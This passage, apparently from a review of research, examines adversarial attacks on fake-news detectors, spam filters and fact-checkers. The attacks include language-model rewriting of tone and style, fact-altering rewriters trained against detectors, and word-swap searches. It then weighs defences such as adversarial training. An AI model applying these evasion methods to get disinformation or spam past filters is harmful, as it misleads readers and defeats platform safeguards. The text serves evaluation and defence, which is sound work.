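All the attacks described so far need feedback from the detector. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tried one that doesn't. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real articles in the style of the National Enquirer, a US tabloid. They then tested 13 detectors on the rewritten articles from PolitiFact, GossipCop and Labeled Unreliable News (LUN), whose fake articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

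The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for real and fake articles. The last row shows SheepDog, the researchers' own detector.

| Detector | PolitiFact, before → after | GossipCop, before → after | LUN, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 79.9 → 71.1 | 70.6 → 67.7 | 79.5 → 66.3 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
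| Llama 2 (13 billion), prompted | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

The test sets contain equal numbers of real and fake articles, so a detector that gave every article the same label would score about 33. Llama 2 scored lower than that on GossipCop, so it must have labeled many tabloid-style real articles as fake and many CNN-style fake articles as real. The trained detectors' scores fell least on GossipCop, perhaps because real celebrity news already reads somewhat like a tabloid.

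The fall in F1 overstates what a propagandist would gain, because half of it may come from the real articles. A propagandist has little reason to rewrite someone else's accurate story as a tabloid piece. The experiment is a good test of whether a detector depends on style, but a less good estimate of how much disguised fake news would get through.

SheepDog is a RoBERTa model that learns to ignore style. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a sober tone and one in a sensational tone. Training then minimises the sum of three penalties:

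$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{news}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$$

The first penalises wrong labels on the original article. The second penalises any difference between the model's prediction for the original and its predictions for the two rewritten versions. The third requires the model to predict which of four faults an article has, such as a lack of credible sources. GPT-3.5 supplies the answers for the fake articles.

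Nearly all the benefit comes from training on the rewritten versions. Without them, SheepDog's score on the restyled LUN articles fell from 85.6 to 53.3, about the same as ordinary RoBERTa. Without the list of faults, it was still 84.8. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training versions and the attacks, so SheepDog might have learned the style of one language model. But when Llama 2 replaced GPT-3.5 in the defence, the score was still 81.9.

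SheepDog also beat RoBERTa by 11 points on the unaltered LUN articles. Wu and colleagues say this is because the test articles come from websites that aren't in the training data, so learning the training websites' house styles doesn't help. That is plausible, but they also describe the split between training and test articles as random, which would normally put articles from the same websites in both sets.

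### Does a neutral tone pass for truth?

Tone is one part of style, and it seems to have a large effect by itself. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, had a language model change the sentiment of articles while leaving the facts alone. In their first test, they made real articles more negative and fake articles more positive:

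| Detector | PolitiFact F1, before → after | GossipCop F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.3 → 59.8 | 74.1 → 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 → 78.4 | 77.1 → 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), prompted | 72.7 → 67.7 | 54.4 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), prompted | 58.4 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 41.4 |

SheepDog's training against changes of style helped but wasn't enough to protect it from the attack. The prompted models lost the least accuracy, mainly because their accuracy was already low. SheepDog was still far more accurate after the attack than either of them was before it.

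Llama 3.1 was most likely to classify fake articles as real when they were rewritten in a neutral tone. Tahmasebi and colleagues had expected detectors to associate positive articles with truth and negative ones with falsehood. The model correctly flagged 22 of the 45 fake articles in the PolitiFact test set. When those 22 were rewritten, it classified ten of the neutral versions as real, compared with four of the positive versions and two of the negative ones. On GossipCop, it flagged 267 of 792 fake articles but classified the neutral versions of 128 of those as real.

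This makes sense if a model has learned that news agencies write in a neutral tone. It also helps propagandists, since a calm version of a false story is easy to produce and may be more believable.

The researchers describe this as a bias of current detectors in general, but their results support that mainly for prompted language models. SheepDog had the opposite problem on neutral GossipCop articles, calling almost everything fake. It labelled 96% of the fake articles correctly but only 7% of the real ones. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, also leaned towards "fake" on those articles.

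AdSent removes tone as a signal by having a language model rewrite every article neutrally before training and again before classification. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 then classifies the neutral version as real or fake. On neutral articles, AdSent scored 87.8 on PolitiFact and about 78 on GossipCop, compared with 83.0 and 39.6 for SheepDog. On PolitiFact articles that imitate particular publications, it scored between 84.4 and 87.7, compared with 79.9 to 82.4 for SheepDog.

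The PolitiFact comparison is limited evidence for AdSent's advantage over SheepDog, because the test set has only 90 articles and AdSent labelled just four more of the neutral ones correctly. AdSent also uses a much larger model, and the comparison doesn't include Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on unaltered articles, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from neutralising the text. A platform using AdSent would also have to pay for a language model to rewrite every article it checked.

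Both the attack and the defence depend on whether rewriting preserves the facts. A misinformation expert compared 30 rewritten PolitiFact articles with the originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but only seven of the ten negative versions did, the lowest share of any tone, mostly because the language model had altered quotations. Ten articles are too few to show that neutral rewriting preserves the facts on a large scale.

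### Changing the facts and keeping the style

SheepDog and AdSent are both designed to make a detector ignore how an article is written. But a detector whose only input is the article has nothing to check its facts against. "The bank sued the union" and "The union sued the bank" contain the same words in the same style, so a bag-of-words model can't distinguish them even if only one is true.

In 2019, Zhou, Guan and colleagues attacked detectors with rewritten articles in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*. Wu and colleagues cite the study for swapping the subjects and objects of sentences, and Przybyła and colleagues count its simple manual edits among the first experimental tests of how robust misinformation detectors are.

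Unlike the usual adversarial example, an edit that alters the facts in a real article changes the correct label from real to fake, and it succeeds if the detector still labels the article real. A detector whose answers never change when an article is reworded could therefore still miss every altered fact.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of attack in *RADAR*. A language model changes the facts in a real article while keeping the tone and the main event. It might swap a name, change a number or date, reverse an outcome, or invent a cause or other detail. In one example, the original report said that the cause of an explosion was not yet known. The model changed the cause to a badly sealed gas line and attributed the claim to a city inspector.

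In RADAR, the rewriter and the detector train against each other for five rounds. In each round, the rewriter alters 500 real articles, and the detector, a DeBERTa model, trains on these and 500 unaltered ones. The rewriter then gets written feedback on what revealed that its articles were altered, and an example of an earlier success. It takes only one small training step per round, which barely changes its parameters, so most of its improvement must come from the feedback and examples.

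Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random real article as more credible than a random altered one, so guessing at random would score 50%. The ranges cover three small language models, which served as the prompted detectors and as the rewriters during training. The "new attacker" is GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 OpenAI model that no detector had trained against.

| Detector | Article only | With retrieved news | New attacker, article only | New attacker, with retrieved news |
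|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models (about 4 billion parameters) | 42.0–55.7% | 55.9–68.4% | 41.1–48.5% | 52.1–60.4% |
| DeBERTa, trained once | 57.4–58.6% | 64.1–71.3% | 57.9–58.7% | 58.8–65.9% |
| DeBERTa, five rounds, fixed rewriter | 51.1–59.9% | 68.3–71.4% | 52.4–54.3% | 63.2–66.5% |
| RADAR | 59.7–68.4% | 74.2–75.6% | 60.3–61.2% | 69.2–69.6% |

No detector did well when given only the article. More than half the time, the prompted models rated GPT-5.3's altered articles as more credible than real ones. RADAR's training helped, but it reached only about 61% against the new attacker, far below the 99.9% on the Kaggle set, where nobody had rewritten the fake articles to sound like real news.

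The prompted detectors were small. A much larger current model would have more information about the events in an article, but that wouldn't help with news from after its training unless the model could look things up.

### Detectors that check the evidence

In the second and fourth columns of results, the detector also received the three most relevant passages from a collection of about 811,000 news articles. To keep the test fair, the collection excluded exact copies of the original article and everything else from the outlet that published it. The passages raised every detector's score, RADAR's by 7 to 15 points.

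Against the new attacker, evidence accounts for a little under half of RADAR's improvement over guessing. The benefit of training against an adaptive rewriter is less certain. When both had evidence, RADAR beat the same detector trained against a fixed rewriter by 3 to 7 points, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't repeat the training to measure how much results vary by chance.

Retrieved evidence helps only if somebody else has covered the story. Scores were 60.9% with or without retrieved passages that shared little wording with the article, but passages with at least moderate overlap added about 10 points. An attacker is therefore probably less likely to be caught inventing an incident in a small town than changing the death toll of a widely reported earthquake.

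Rewording can also mislead a system that has the right evidence. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues tested six early systems, including the four best entries in FEVER, a fact-checking challenge. Given a claim, each system had to find relevant sentences in Wikipedia and decide whether they supported it, refuted it or did neither.

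The researchers wrote 61 rules that turned common types of claim into less familiar ones. For example, one claim was that Philip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*, which is false because Wikipedia names Peter Yates as the director and D'Antoni as the producer. The reworded version, "There is a movie directed by" D'Antoni "called Bullitt", is also false. Other rules added a negation, which made the claim true and so changed the correct answer.

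They also measured how often each attack produced a grammatical claim with the right label. An attack's potency is the average number of points the systems lost from a perfect score, multiplied by that share:

| Attack | Points lost from a perfect score | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2 | 89.5% | 56.5 |
| None (original claims) | 44.8 | 97.0% | 43.5 |
| Automatically learned rules (best version) | 57.8 | 62.5% | 36.2 |
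| Synonyms and machine paraphrasing | 65.6 | 34.0% | 22.3 |

The hand-written rules cut the systems' average score from about 55 to 37, even though the evidence in Wikipedia hadn't changed. Paraphrasing appeared to lower scores slightly more, but two thirds of the paraphrased claims were ungrammatical or had the wrong label. Once the researchers allowed for this, the paraphrased claims were a weaker test than the original ones.

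Later models are also vulnerable to rewording when they compare a claim with evidence. In TREPAT's fact-checking test, complete rewordings changed 64% of BERT's verdicts and 55% of the larger Gemma's within 50 queries. The attack had an advantage because it could edit both the claim and the evidence, while a propagandist can usually control only the claim.

Some of the changed verdicts in such tests are also correct. In one example from the TREPAT paper, BERT-ATTACK edited a claim to describe *Hannah and Her Sisters* as a 1987 film instead of a 1986 one. A fact-checker would be right to change its verdict after that edit.

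The CheckThat! organisers found that attacks very often changed a text's meaning. For the fact-checking task, annotators read 100 successful attacks by each team on the specially trained RoBERTa. The two leading teams had changed all of that model's verdicts, but only 11% of OpenFact's sampled texts and 7% of TextTrojaners' kept their original meaning. SINAI, which came last in the automatic ranking, kept the meaning in 99% of its sampled texts. It had replaced letters with similar-looking characters, such as "l" with "1", and changed only half of the verdicts.

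The difference barely showed in the benchmark's measure of meaning, where successful attacks by OpenFact and TextTrojaners had average similarities of 0.82 and 0.84, compared with 0.89 for SINAI. Changing a single year can change whether a claim is true while hardly affecting how similar the two passages are.

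## What does the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy measure?

The accuracy gap measures how often a particular search, within particular limits on editing, found a rewording that changed a model's answer. The real damage a spammer or propagandist could do could be much smaller or much larger than the gap suggests. Experimenters choose which texts to attack, how much the attack may change and how extensively it searches, and each choice can move the result by tens of percentage points even if the model stays the same.

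In symbols, adversarial accuracy is

$$A = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(a(x)) = y\big], \qquad a(x) \in B(x)$$

$D$ is the collection of test texts $x$ with their labels $y$, and $f$ is the classifier. $B(x)$ is the set of rewordings of $x$ that the limits allow, and $a(x)$ is the one the attack produces. Of these terms, only $f$ describes the model. The formula also assumes that $y$ is still the right label for the altered text.

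### Equal accuracy, different amounts of spam

Suppose a test set contains 5,000 spam messages and 2,500 ham messages, about the mix in a random tenth of trec07p, and a filter classifies all of them correctly. Three attacks might then give these results:

| Attack | Spam that passes | Ham that the filter blocks | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters only spam, and 60% of it passes | 3,000 | 0 | 60.0% |
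| Alters both classes, and 40% of each flips | 2,000 | 1,000 | 60.0% |
| Alters only ham, and all of it flips | 0 | 2,500 | 66.7% |

The first two attacks produce the same 40-point gap, but the first gets 50% more spam into inboxes than the second. The third produces a 33-point gap without getting any additional spam into inboxes.

The main trec07p studies counted ham misclassified as spam among the errors their attacks caused, although no spammer wants ham to be flagged and the people who write ham have no reason to disguise it as spam. One of the examples that Lei and colleagues print is the programming question that their attack turned from ham into spam. About a third of trec07p is ham, so an attack on spam alone couldn't push an accurate filter's score much below 33%, even if every spam message passed. Naive Bayes fell to 15.1% in the 2018 word-swap study, so at least half of the ham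 must have been mislabeled.

The published accuracies therefore only set bounds on how much spam got through. These bounds assume that the test emails had the same mix of spam and ham as the whole corpus:

| Attack and model | Adversarial accuracy | Spam that passed, at least | Spam that passed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps, naive Bayes | 15.1% | 77% | 100% |
| Word swaps, LSTM | 39.8% | 40% | 90% |
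| Word swaps, word CNN | 64.5% | 3% | 53% |
| Sentences and words, LSTM | 31.1% | 53% | 100% |
| Sentences and words, word CNN | 48.6% | 27% | 77% |

The CNN's result under word swaps could reflect an attack that is nearly useless to spammers or one that gets half their mail past the filter. Publishing the two error rates separately would have shown which.

### How much editing, and how good a search?

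Lei and colleagues also tested three ways of choosing word swaps against the same CNN, with the same list of replacements and no sentence paraphrasing. These are the attack success rates when the attack could change 5% or 20% of the words:

| Search method | News, 5% | News, 20% | trec07p, 5% | trec07p, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier gradient method | 9.9% | 12.8% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Greedy search from 2018 | 26.2% | 28.4% | 5.1% | 24.9% |
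| Lei and colleagues' gradient-guided search | 39.7% | 45.4% | 12.9% | 45.3% |

On trec07p, the attack success rate against a single filter ranges from under 1% to 45%. The edit budget also changes how the two tasks compare. With the gradient-guided search, spam and news look equally vulnerable at a 20% budget, but news looks three times as vulnerable at 5%. This may be because news articles are longer, so a 5% budget allows more word swaps.

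Sentence paraphrasing matters just as much. When Lei and colleagues attacked an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, changing 10% of the words fooled it on only about 5% of reviews. Paraphrasing up to 60% of the sentences first raised the success rate to almost 60%.

A weak search always overstates the model's robustness, because the accuracy figure ignores any successful rewording that the search missed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about image classifiers, where later, stronger attacks had shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than first reported.

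They suggest looking out for "hardness inversion", in which a model seems more robust against a more powerful attacker. The table above shows a case. The earlier gradient method needs the model's internals, while the greedy search needs only its scores, yet the greedy search did far better. An attacker with the internals could also run the greedy search, so the gradient method's 3.4% reflects a poor search. Testing with the gradient method alone would have made the filter look almost immune.

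The number of queries can matter more than anything else, as BERT-ATTACK's complete failure with only 50 queries per article shows.

### Do the altered texts keep their labels?

Both trec07p studies checked whether people still gave the altered texts their original labels. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* had paid online workers label the original and altered versions of 100 random test texts, and averaged five answers for each. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization*, Lei and colleagues showed five people 60 texts, half of them altered, and took the majority's answer.

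| Study | Texts | Correct on originals | Correct on altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps (2018) | trec07p emails | 87% | 93% |
| Word swaps (2018) | News articles | 64% | 58% |
| Sentences and words (2019) | trec07p emails | 80% | 80% |
| Sentences and words (2019) | News articles | 70% | 50% |

Both teams concluded that their altered texts kept the original meaning well enough. The email results are consistent with that, but the measurements are too imprecise to show much more, especially in the later study. That study used sixty texts from three collections, half of them altered, so each percentage is probably based on ten texts. An accuracy of 80% on email would then mean eight correct out of ten, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The fall from 70% to 50% on news would be a difference of two articles. If readers were really 60% accurate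 on both versions, a difference of two or more would occur about half the time.

The 2018 sample is larger but still small. If it had 100 texts from each collection, the margin of error on the difference between original and altered texts is 4 to 8 points for email and 6 to 13 points for news, depending on how much the five answers about each text agreed. So the apparent improvement on altered emails could easily be chance.

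The low score on unaltered news is a bigger problem than the sample size. Half of the articles are fake, so guessing every time would give a score of 50%. If readers recognised some articles as real or fake and guessed the rest, a score of 64% means that they recognised only 28% of the originals. If the attack had turned every article into gibberish, their score would have fallen to about 50%. That is a drop of 14 points, barely more than the upper estimate of the margin of error. The experiment could barely have detected that drop, let alone the effect of changing a few facts.

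It is also unclear what "a person would still give it the original label" means when people get a third of the originals wrong. The LSTM got 93% of the unaltered articles right, so it was using something that readers either didn't notice or didn't connect with truth, such as the traces of particular websites described earlier. The gap on this collection probably measures how easily an attack can disturb those traces, which is little evidence of whether the model could tell a disguised falsehood from a true report.

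The problem is milder for email. People labelled only 87% of the original emails correctly, compared with 99.1% for the LSTM, and the 2018 paper attributes this to the lack of a standard definition of ham. A reader who sees only the text of a newsletter can't know whether the recipient signed up for it.

The same paper lists errors that its attack introduced. In a headline about a claim of responsibility for a shooting, the attack changed "shooting" to "filming" in one version and to "ceasefire" in another. Elsewhere it changed "Monday, March 16" to a Thursday. Each of these edits makes a true news report false, although a spam email with similar edits would still be spam.

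A better test is to show people both versions and ask whether the meaning changed, because they don't need to know whether the story is true. Przybyła and colleagues did this for the fact-checking part of the CheckThat! shared task. Two people judged each of 600 pairs, and a third settled disagreements. A changed name, year or place counted as a change of meaning. Combining these judgements with the automatic results reverses the ranking. About 50% of the attacks by SINAI, last in the official ranking, changed the classifier's verdict and kept the meaning, compared with 11% for OpenFact and 7% for TextTrojaners, the two leading teams. This comparison slightly understates the two leaders' success, since a change of meaning doesn't always change whether a claim is true.

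### Stricter limits make most attacks fail

Morris and colleagues measured how much of an attack's success comes from allowing bad edits. They asked people whether altered reviews kept their meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70, both below the 4 that meant "agree". For half of TextFooler's outputs, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original text. Judges could also tell TextFooler's sentences from untouched ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

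They then tightened TextFooler's limits until people did agree, on average, that the meaning had survived. The minimum similarity between a word and its replacement rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the altered text had to score at least 0.98 for similarity to the original, and no swap could add a grammatical error. The attack's success rate against BERT, on five collections of reviews and sentence pairs, fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

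Most of the fall in the attack's success rate came from the rule about individual words. On Yelp reviews, the strict attack succeeded 5.3% of the time. Dropping only the word rule raised the rate to 74.6%, while dropping only the grammar check raised it to 5.8%.

The researchers also swapped the search methods while holding the limits fixed, using sentences from film reviews:

| Search method | Original limits | Queries | Strict limits | Queries |
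|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1% | 77 | 10.6% | 27 |
| GeneticAttack's evolutionary search | 95.0% | 3,226 | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The better search added 1 to 4 points, and the looser limits added more than 80. TextFooler had originally looked like the stronger attack because its limits were looser.

Morris and colleagues didn't test trec07p or the news collections, so these results don't transfer directly to them. But swaps like "dear" to "pricey" would presumably fail the stricter rules, so the older gaps would probably shrink a good deal.

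One good reply to this is that a threshold of 0.98 on an automatic measure must also reject many rewordings that a reader would accept, so a low success rate doesn't prove that few valid rewordings exist. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would perform on paraphrases that do preserve meaning and grammar. TREPAT's results suggest that better paraphrases recover some of the lost attack success.

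The other reply, which Morris and colleagues also accept, is that the right limits depend on the attacker, and such strict limits suit fabricated journalism better than spam.

### Spammers don't have to start from an existing email

Gilmer and colleagues question why an attacker should stay close to an original text at all. They sort attacks by what the attacker may submit. In a content-preserving attack, the attacker starts with a given example and can alter it as long as the content survives. In a content-constrained attack, the attacker can submit anything that carries the required payload. Spam is content-constrained, because the spammer only needs the advertisement to arrive and can write it from scratch.

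The 2018 attack could only swap words in the mortgage email from the first section, which is why it produced "pricey landowner". A human spammer would more likely rewrite the email from scratch as two polite sentences offering a quote.

Fake news fits the scheme less neatly. A political operation needs to get a particular claim to readers, while a site funded by advertising only needs a story that passes for a real one. The second case is closer to what Gilmer and colleagues call non-suspicious input.

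On this view, small-edit experiments understate the threat. If every permitted rewording of a spam email still carries the payload, then the permitted rewordings are a tiny part of what the spammer could send, and the worst case over the larger set is at least as bad. The experiments also count success per message, while a spammer needs only one draft that works and can then send it to millions. If an attack can get 35% of drafts past a filter, and drafts succeed or fail independently, a spammer with five drafts has an 88% chance that at least one passes. (Independence is generous, since five drafts of the same offer have a lot in common.)

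Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, make a related complaint about research on text. They argue that most papers mix up purposes such as security, evaluation and data augmentation, and so leave the attacker's goal unclear. They recommend testing on security tasks and following the goals of real attackers. They released a benchmark, Advbench, and a simple attack based on hand-written rules, which they found more practical than the elaborate methods. Advbench covers disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information, with two datasets for each, according to *Q-FAKER* (2025), which describes a later attack tested on the benchmark. *Q-FAKER* still grades its altered texts by the older criteria of similarity to the original, fluency and grammatical errors.

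The case for small edits is mainly practical. When experimenters make small edits to a labelled text, they can presume the label still holds, and they can compare two models on the same test. If an attacker writes freely, a person has to decide whether each result is still spam. Small edits can also be realistic. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier spam research from their critique because it gave a good reason for limiting the number of changes.

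Another part of their argument suggests that the gap may overstate how vulnerable a deployed filter is. They consider who moves first and whether the game repeats. In most experiments, the defender trains a model once and the attacker then has unlimited time to study it. The defender of a real spam filter gets another turn. If a spammer's method produces messages without reference to the current filter, the defender can collect those messages and train on them. The attacker can then respond, but a fixed test set doesn't capture these later moves by either side.

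### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, doubt that real attackers behave anything like the simulated ones in experiments. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the model gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which were sent to human experts. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

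This evidence comes from working systems, which is rare in this field, but it has limits. An incident database contains only what people notice and report, so it can miss spam that reaches the inbox. The phishing sample includes only pages that the model classified with low confidence, so it excludes any page that the model confidently misclassified as legitimate. However, many laboratory attacks stop soon after the label flips, and some of those would have fallen in the low-confidence group. Apruzzese and colleagues address whether real attackers compute gradients in their conference slides, answering that they "cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions and adds that outsiders normally can't query them.

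The objection that "real attackers don't compute gradients" also doesn't apply to many attacks on text. The 2018 synonym search, DeepWordBug and TextFooler use no gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers the objection for malware and replies that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones, which is a slower version of the same search. Real attackers may therefore not need gradients. But the text attacks do need a numerical score from the classifier and usually hundreds or thousands of queries, and a spammer normally has neither.

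Apruzzese and colleagues also object to using the number of queries to measure the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own knowledge of phishing, so the main resource they used was presumably their time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that the researchers found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

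The two criticisms can both be right. Small-edit experiments give the attacker too little freedom in wording, which shrinks the gap, and too much access to the model, which widens it. The experiments don't show which effect is larger. Tests on deployed filters with freely rewritten emails, like the one in which Gmail's miss rate rose from 1.8% to 19.5%, come closer to real conditions.

### What a working filter sees besides the text

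Deployed filters use evidence besides a message's words. Email providers check whether a message comes from the domain it claims, using three standards. SPF lets a domain list the servers that may send its mail, DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC lets the domain specify what receiving servers should do when these checks fail. Providers also track the reputation of each sending address and domain, based on how recipients treated its earlier mail. The trec07p experiments removed the headers that these checks rely on.

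Apruzzese and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in Facebook's spam detection. Its first layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which attempt triggered the response. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how the usual measure, the share of altered test items that a model gets right, applies to real deployments.

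Extra layers greatly reduce the amount of spam that an attack on the text can deliver, but they may not reduce the spammer's incentive to attack. Suppose a spammer sends a million emails, sender checks reject 90% whatever the wording, and the text classifier catches 99% of the rest. Then 1,000 reach the inbox. If rewording gets 60% of the emails that pass the sender checks past the classifier, 60,000 reach the inbox. Without the sender checks, the numbers would be 10,000 and 600,000, so rewording multiplies the spammer's deliveries by 60 in both cases. In practice the gain would probably shrink over time, because recipients would report the new emails and the sender's reputation would fall.

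Sender checks also have limits. Authentication shows which domain sent a message, not whether its owner is honest, so a spammer can pass by registering a new domain and setting up all three standards correctly. Emails from a supplier's hijacked account also pass, and they benefit from the supplier's good reputation. If one contains a fraudulent invoice, its wording may be one of the few clues a filter has left.

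## Which defences narrow the gap, and at what cost?

Several defences narrow the accuracy gap with little loss of accuracy on unaltered text. Retraining an LSTM on attacked emails raised its accuracy under attack from 31.1% to 50.1% on the trec07p spam collection. On a smaller collection, a filter that randomly deletes most of an email's words before classifying it kept about 95% accuracy under attacks that reduced an undefended model's accuracy to between 36% and 95%. But these tests all used attacks that edit an existing text, and the only defence with a mathematical guarantee typically covers about ten changed words or fewer.

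### Spreading the weight over more words

A spammer has to make more edits to evade a linear filter whose weights are more even. Suppose a spam email scores 3.0 above the threshold. If the filter's largest weights are about 1.5, two well-chosen edits get the email through. If no weight is larger than 0.2, the spammer needs at least 15.

Rota Bulò and colleagues compared an ordinary SVM with three versions designed to resist evasion. InvarSVM trains for the worst case an attacker could produce by changing a fixed number of words in each email. NashSVM treats training as a game between the filter and a spammer who is penalised for each change. The researchers' own version adds randomness to that game. The filter learns a range for each weight and draws from it, and the simulated spammer also chooses edits at random. This is meant to force a spammer who doesn't know the exact weights to make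 more changes to be equally sure of getting through.

The researchers trained each filter on 1,000 trec07p emails, using 1,000 words, and tested it on about 2,000 later ones. InvarSVM and the randomised version were more robust and had more even weights. The randomness itself probably did not help, because InvarSVM has none and the test assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the filter, from whom randomness could hide nothing. The researchers leave the question open.

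Training against a simulated spammer moves the filter's boundary closer to legitimate mail, so the filter can block more of it. This did little harm on trec07p, where the four filters caught similar amounts of unaltered spam when each blocked 1% of legitimate mail. In a repeat of the experiment with malicious PDF files, the two more robust models were slightly worse at catching unaltered ones.

Game-based training assumes that each side knows a lot about the other, as in the work of Dalvi and colleagues. Gallego Alcalá calls this assumption unrealistic, but when Rota Bulò and colleagues tested the three filters against an attacker who didn't follow the game's assumptions, two still did better than the ordinary SVM.

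### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked texts to the training data. Lei and colleagues did it as follows:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
2. Pick 20% of the training texts at random, which is around 13,000 emails for trec07p and 1,000 articles for the news collection.
3. Run the sentence-and-word paraphrasing attack on them.
4. Give the altered texts their correct labels, add them to the training data and train again.

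| Collection and model | Clean accuracy, before → after | Adversarial accuracy, before → after | Accuracy gap, before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trec07p, LSTM | 99.7% → 99.5% | 31.1% → 50.1% | 68.6 → 49.4 |
| trec07p, word CNN | 99.1% → 99.2% | 48.6% → 54.2% | 50.5 → 45.0 |
| News, LSTM | 93.3% → 94.5% | 16.5% → 32.7% | 76.8 → 61.8 |
| News, word CNN | 93.1% → 93.8% | 35.4% → 40.0% | 57.7 → 53.8 |

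Clean accuracy hardly changed, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. The main drawback is the extra computation, since someone has to attack thousands of texts and then retrain the model.

Retraining helped modestly. The attack still turned about half of the retrained LSTM's correct labels on trec07p into errors, and the CNN gained only about five points on each collection. On Yelp reviews, the CNN gained 21 points and the LSTM 17, so the CNN's smaller gains here don't reflect a general weakness of CNNs.

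It is less clear whether the gain would survive an attack designed against the retrained model. Lei and colleagues don't say whether they reran the attack on the new model or reused the texts that had fooled the old one. Reused texts would be an easier test, since altered texts tend to lose much of their effect on a different model. Adversarial accuracy stayed as low as 50%, which is weak evidence that they reran the attack.

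Even then, the model faced the same attack method it had trained on. The RoBERTa model in the CheckThat! shared task had this kind of protection, and two new attacks still defeated it. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies that also found that adversarial training usually works well against the attack used in training and less well against others.

FreeLB, a variant that takes less computation, doesn't need altered texts. During training, it shifts the word vectors slightly in whatever direction most increases the model's error. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained this way on 200 emails from SpamAssassin and 200 articles from LUN, the unreliable-news collection used to test SheepDog. TextFooler cut its accuracy on the emails from 97.0% to 51.0%, and BERT-ATTACK cut it to 57.5%. On the articles, its accuracy was 90.0%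 under TextFooler and 87.0% under BERT-ATTACK. In the 2024 tests, which used different samples and time limits, an undefended model's accuracy under the same two attacks was 36.2% and 54.6% on the emails, and 64.6% and 57.2% on the articles. So FreeLB seems to have helped a good deal on news and much less on spam.

### Retraining as the attacks arrive

A filter's owner can also wait for real attacks and train the filter on those. In the ACAT system of elShehaby and colleagues, a second model checks for emails altered to fool the filter. It examines the numbers in the filter's last layers, where a small change of wording often makes a large difference. The system saves the emails it catches and uses them in the next training session.

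Repeated training has a known problem, which is that a network can forget what it learned earlier. A spammer could then go back to an old trick. ACAT tries to prevent this by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data. The researchers compared this with plain fine-tuning, using an LSTM trained on Enron-Spam and attacked with TextFooler:

| Method | Accuracy on the attacked test set, before | After one session | After three sessions | Lowest accuracy on the original training emails |
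|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAT's penalty | 69.7% | 86.7% | 88.0% | about 99.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.7% | 94.5% | 96.4% | 97.8% |

The penalty preserved the filter's performance on ordinary mail, while fine-tuning lost up to 1.7 points there but did 8 points better under attack. Fine-tuning was clearly better on attacked mail, since the reported standard deviations, with five repetitions, give confidence intervals after the third session of roughly 94.8–97.9% for fine-tuning and 86.5–89.5% for the penalty. elShehaby and colleagues nevertheless call the difference insignificant because the intervals "mostly overlap". The figures for attacked mail come from a test set that mixes altered and unaltered emails, so they aren't directly comparable with the adversarial accuracies in other studies.

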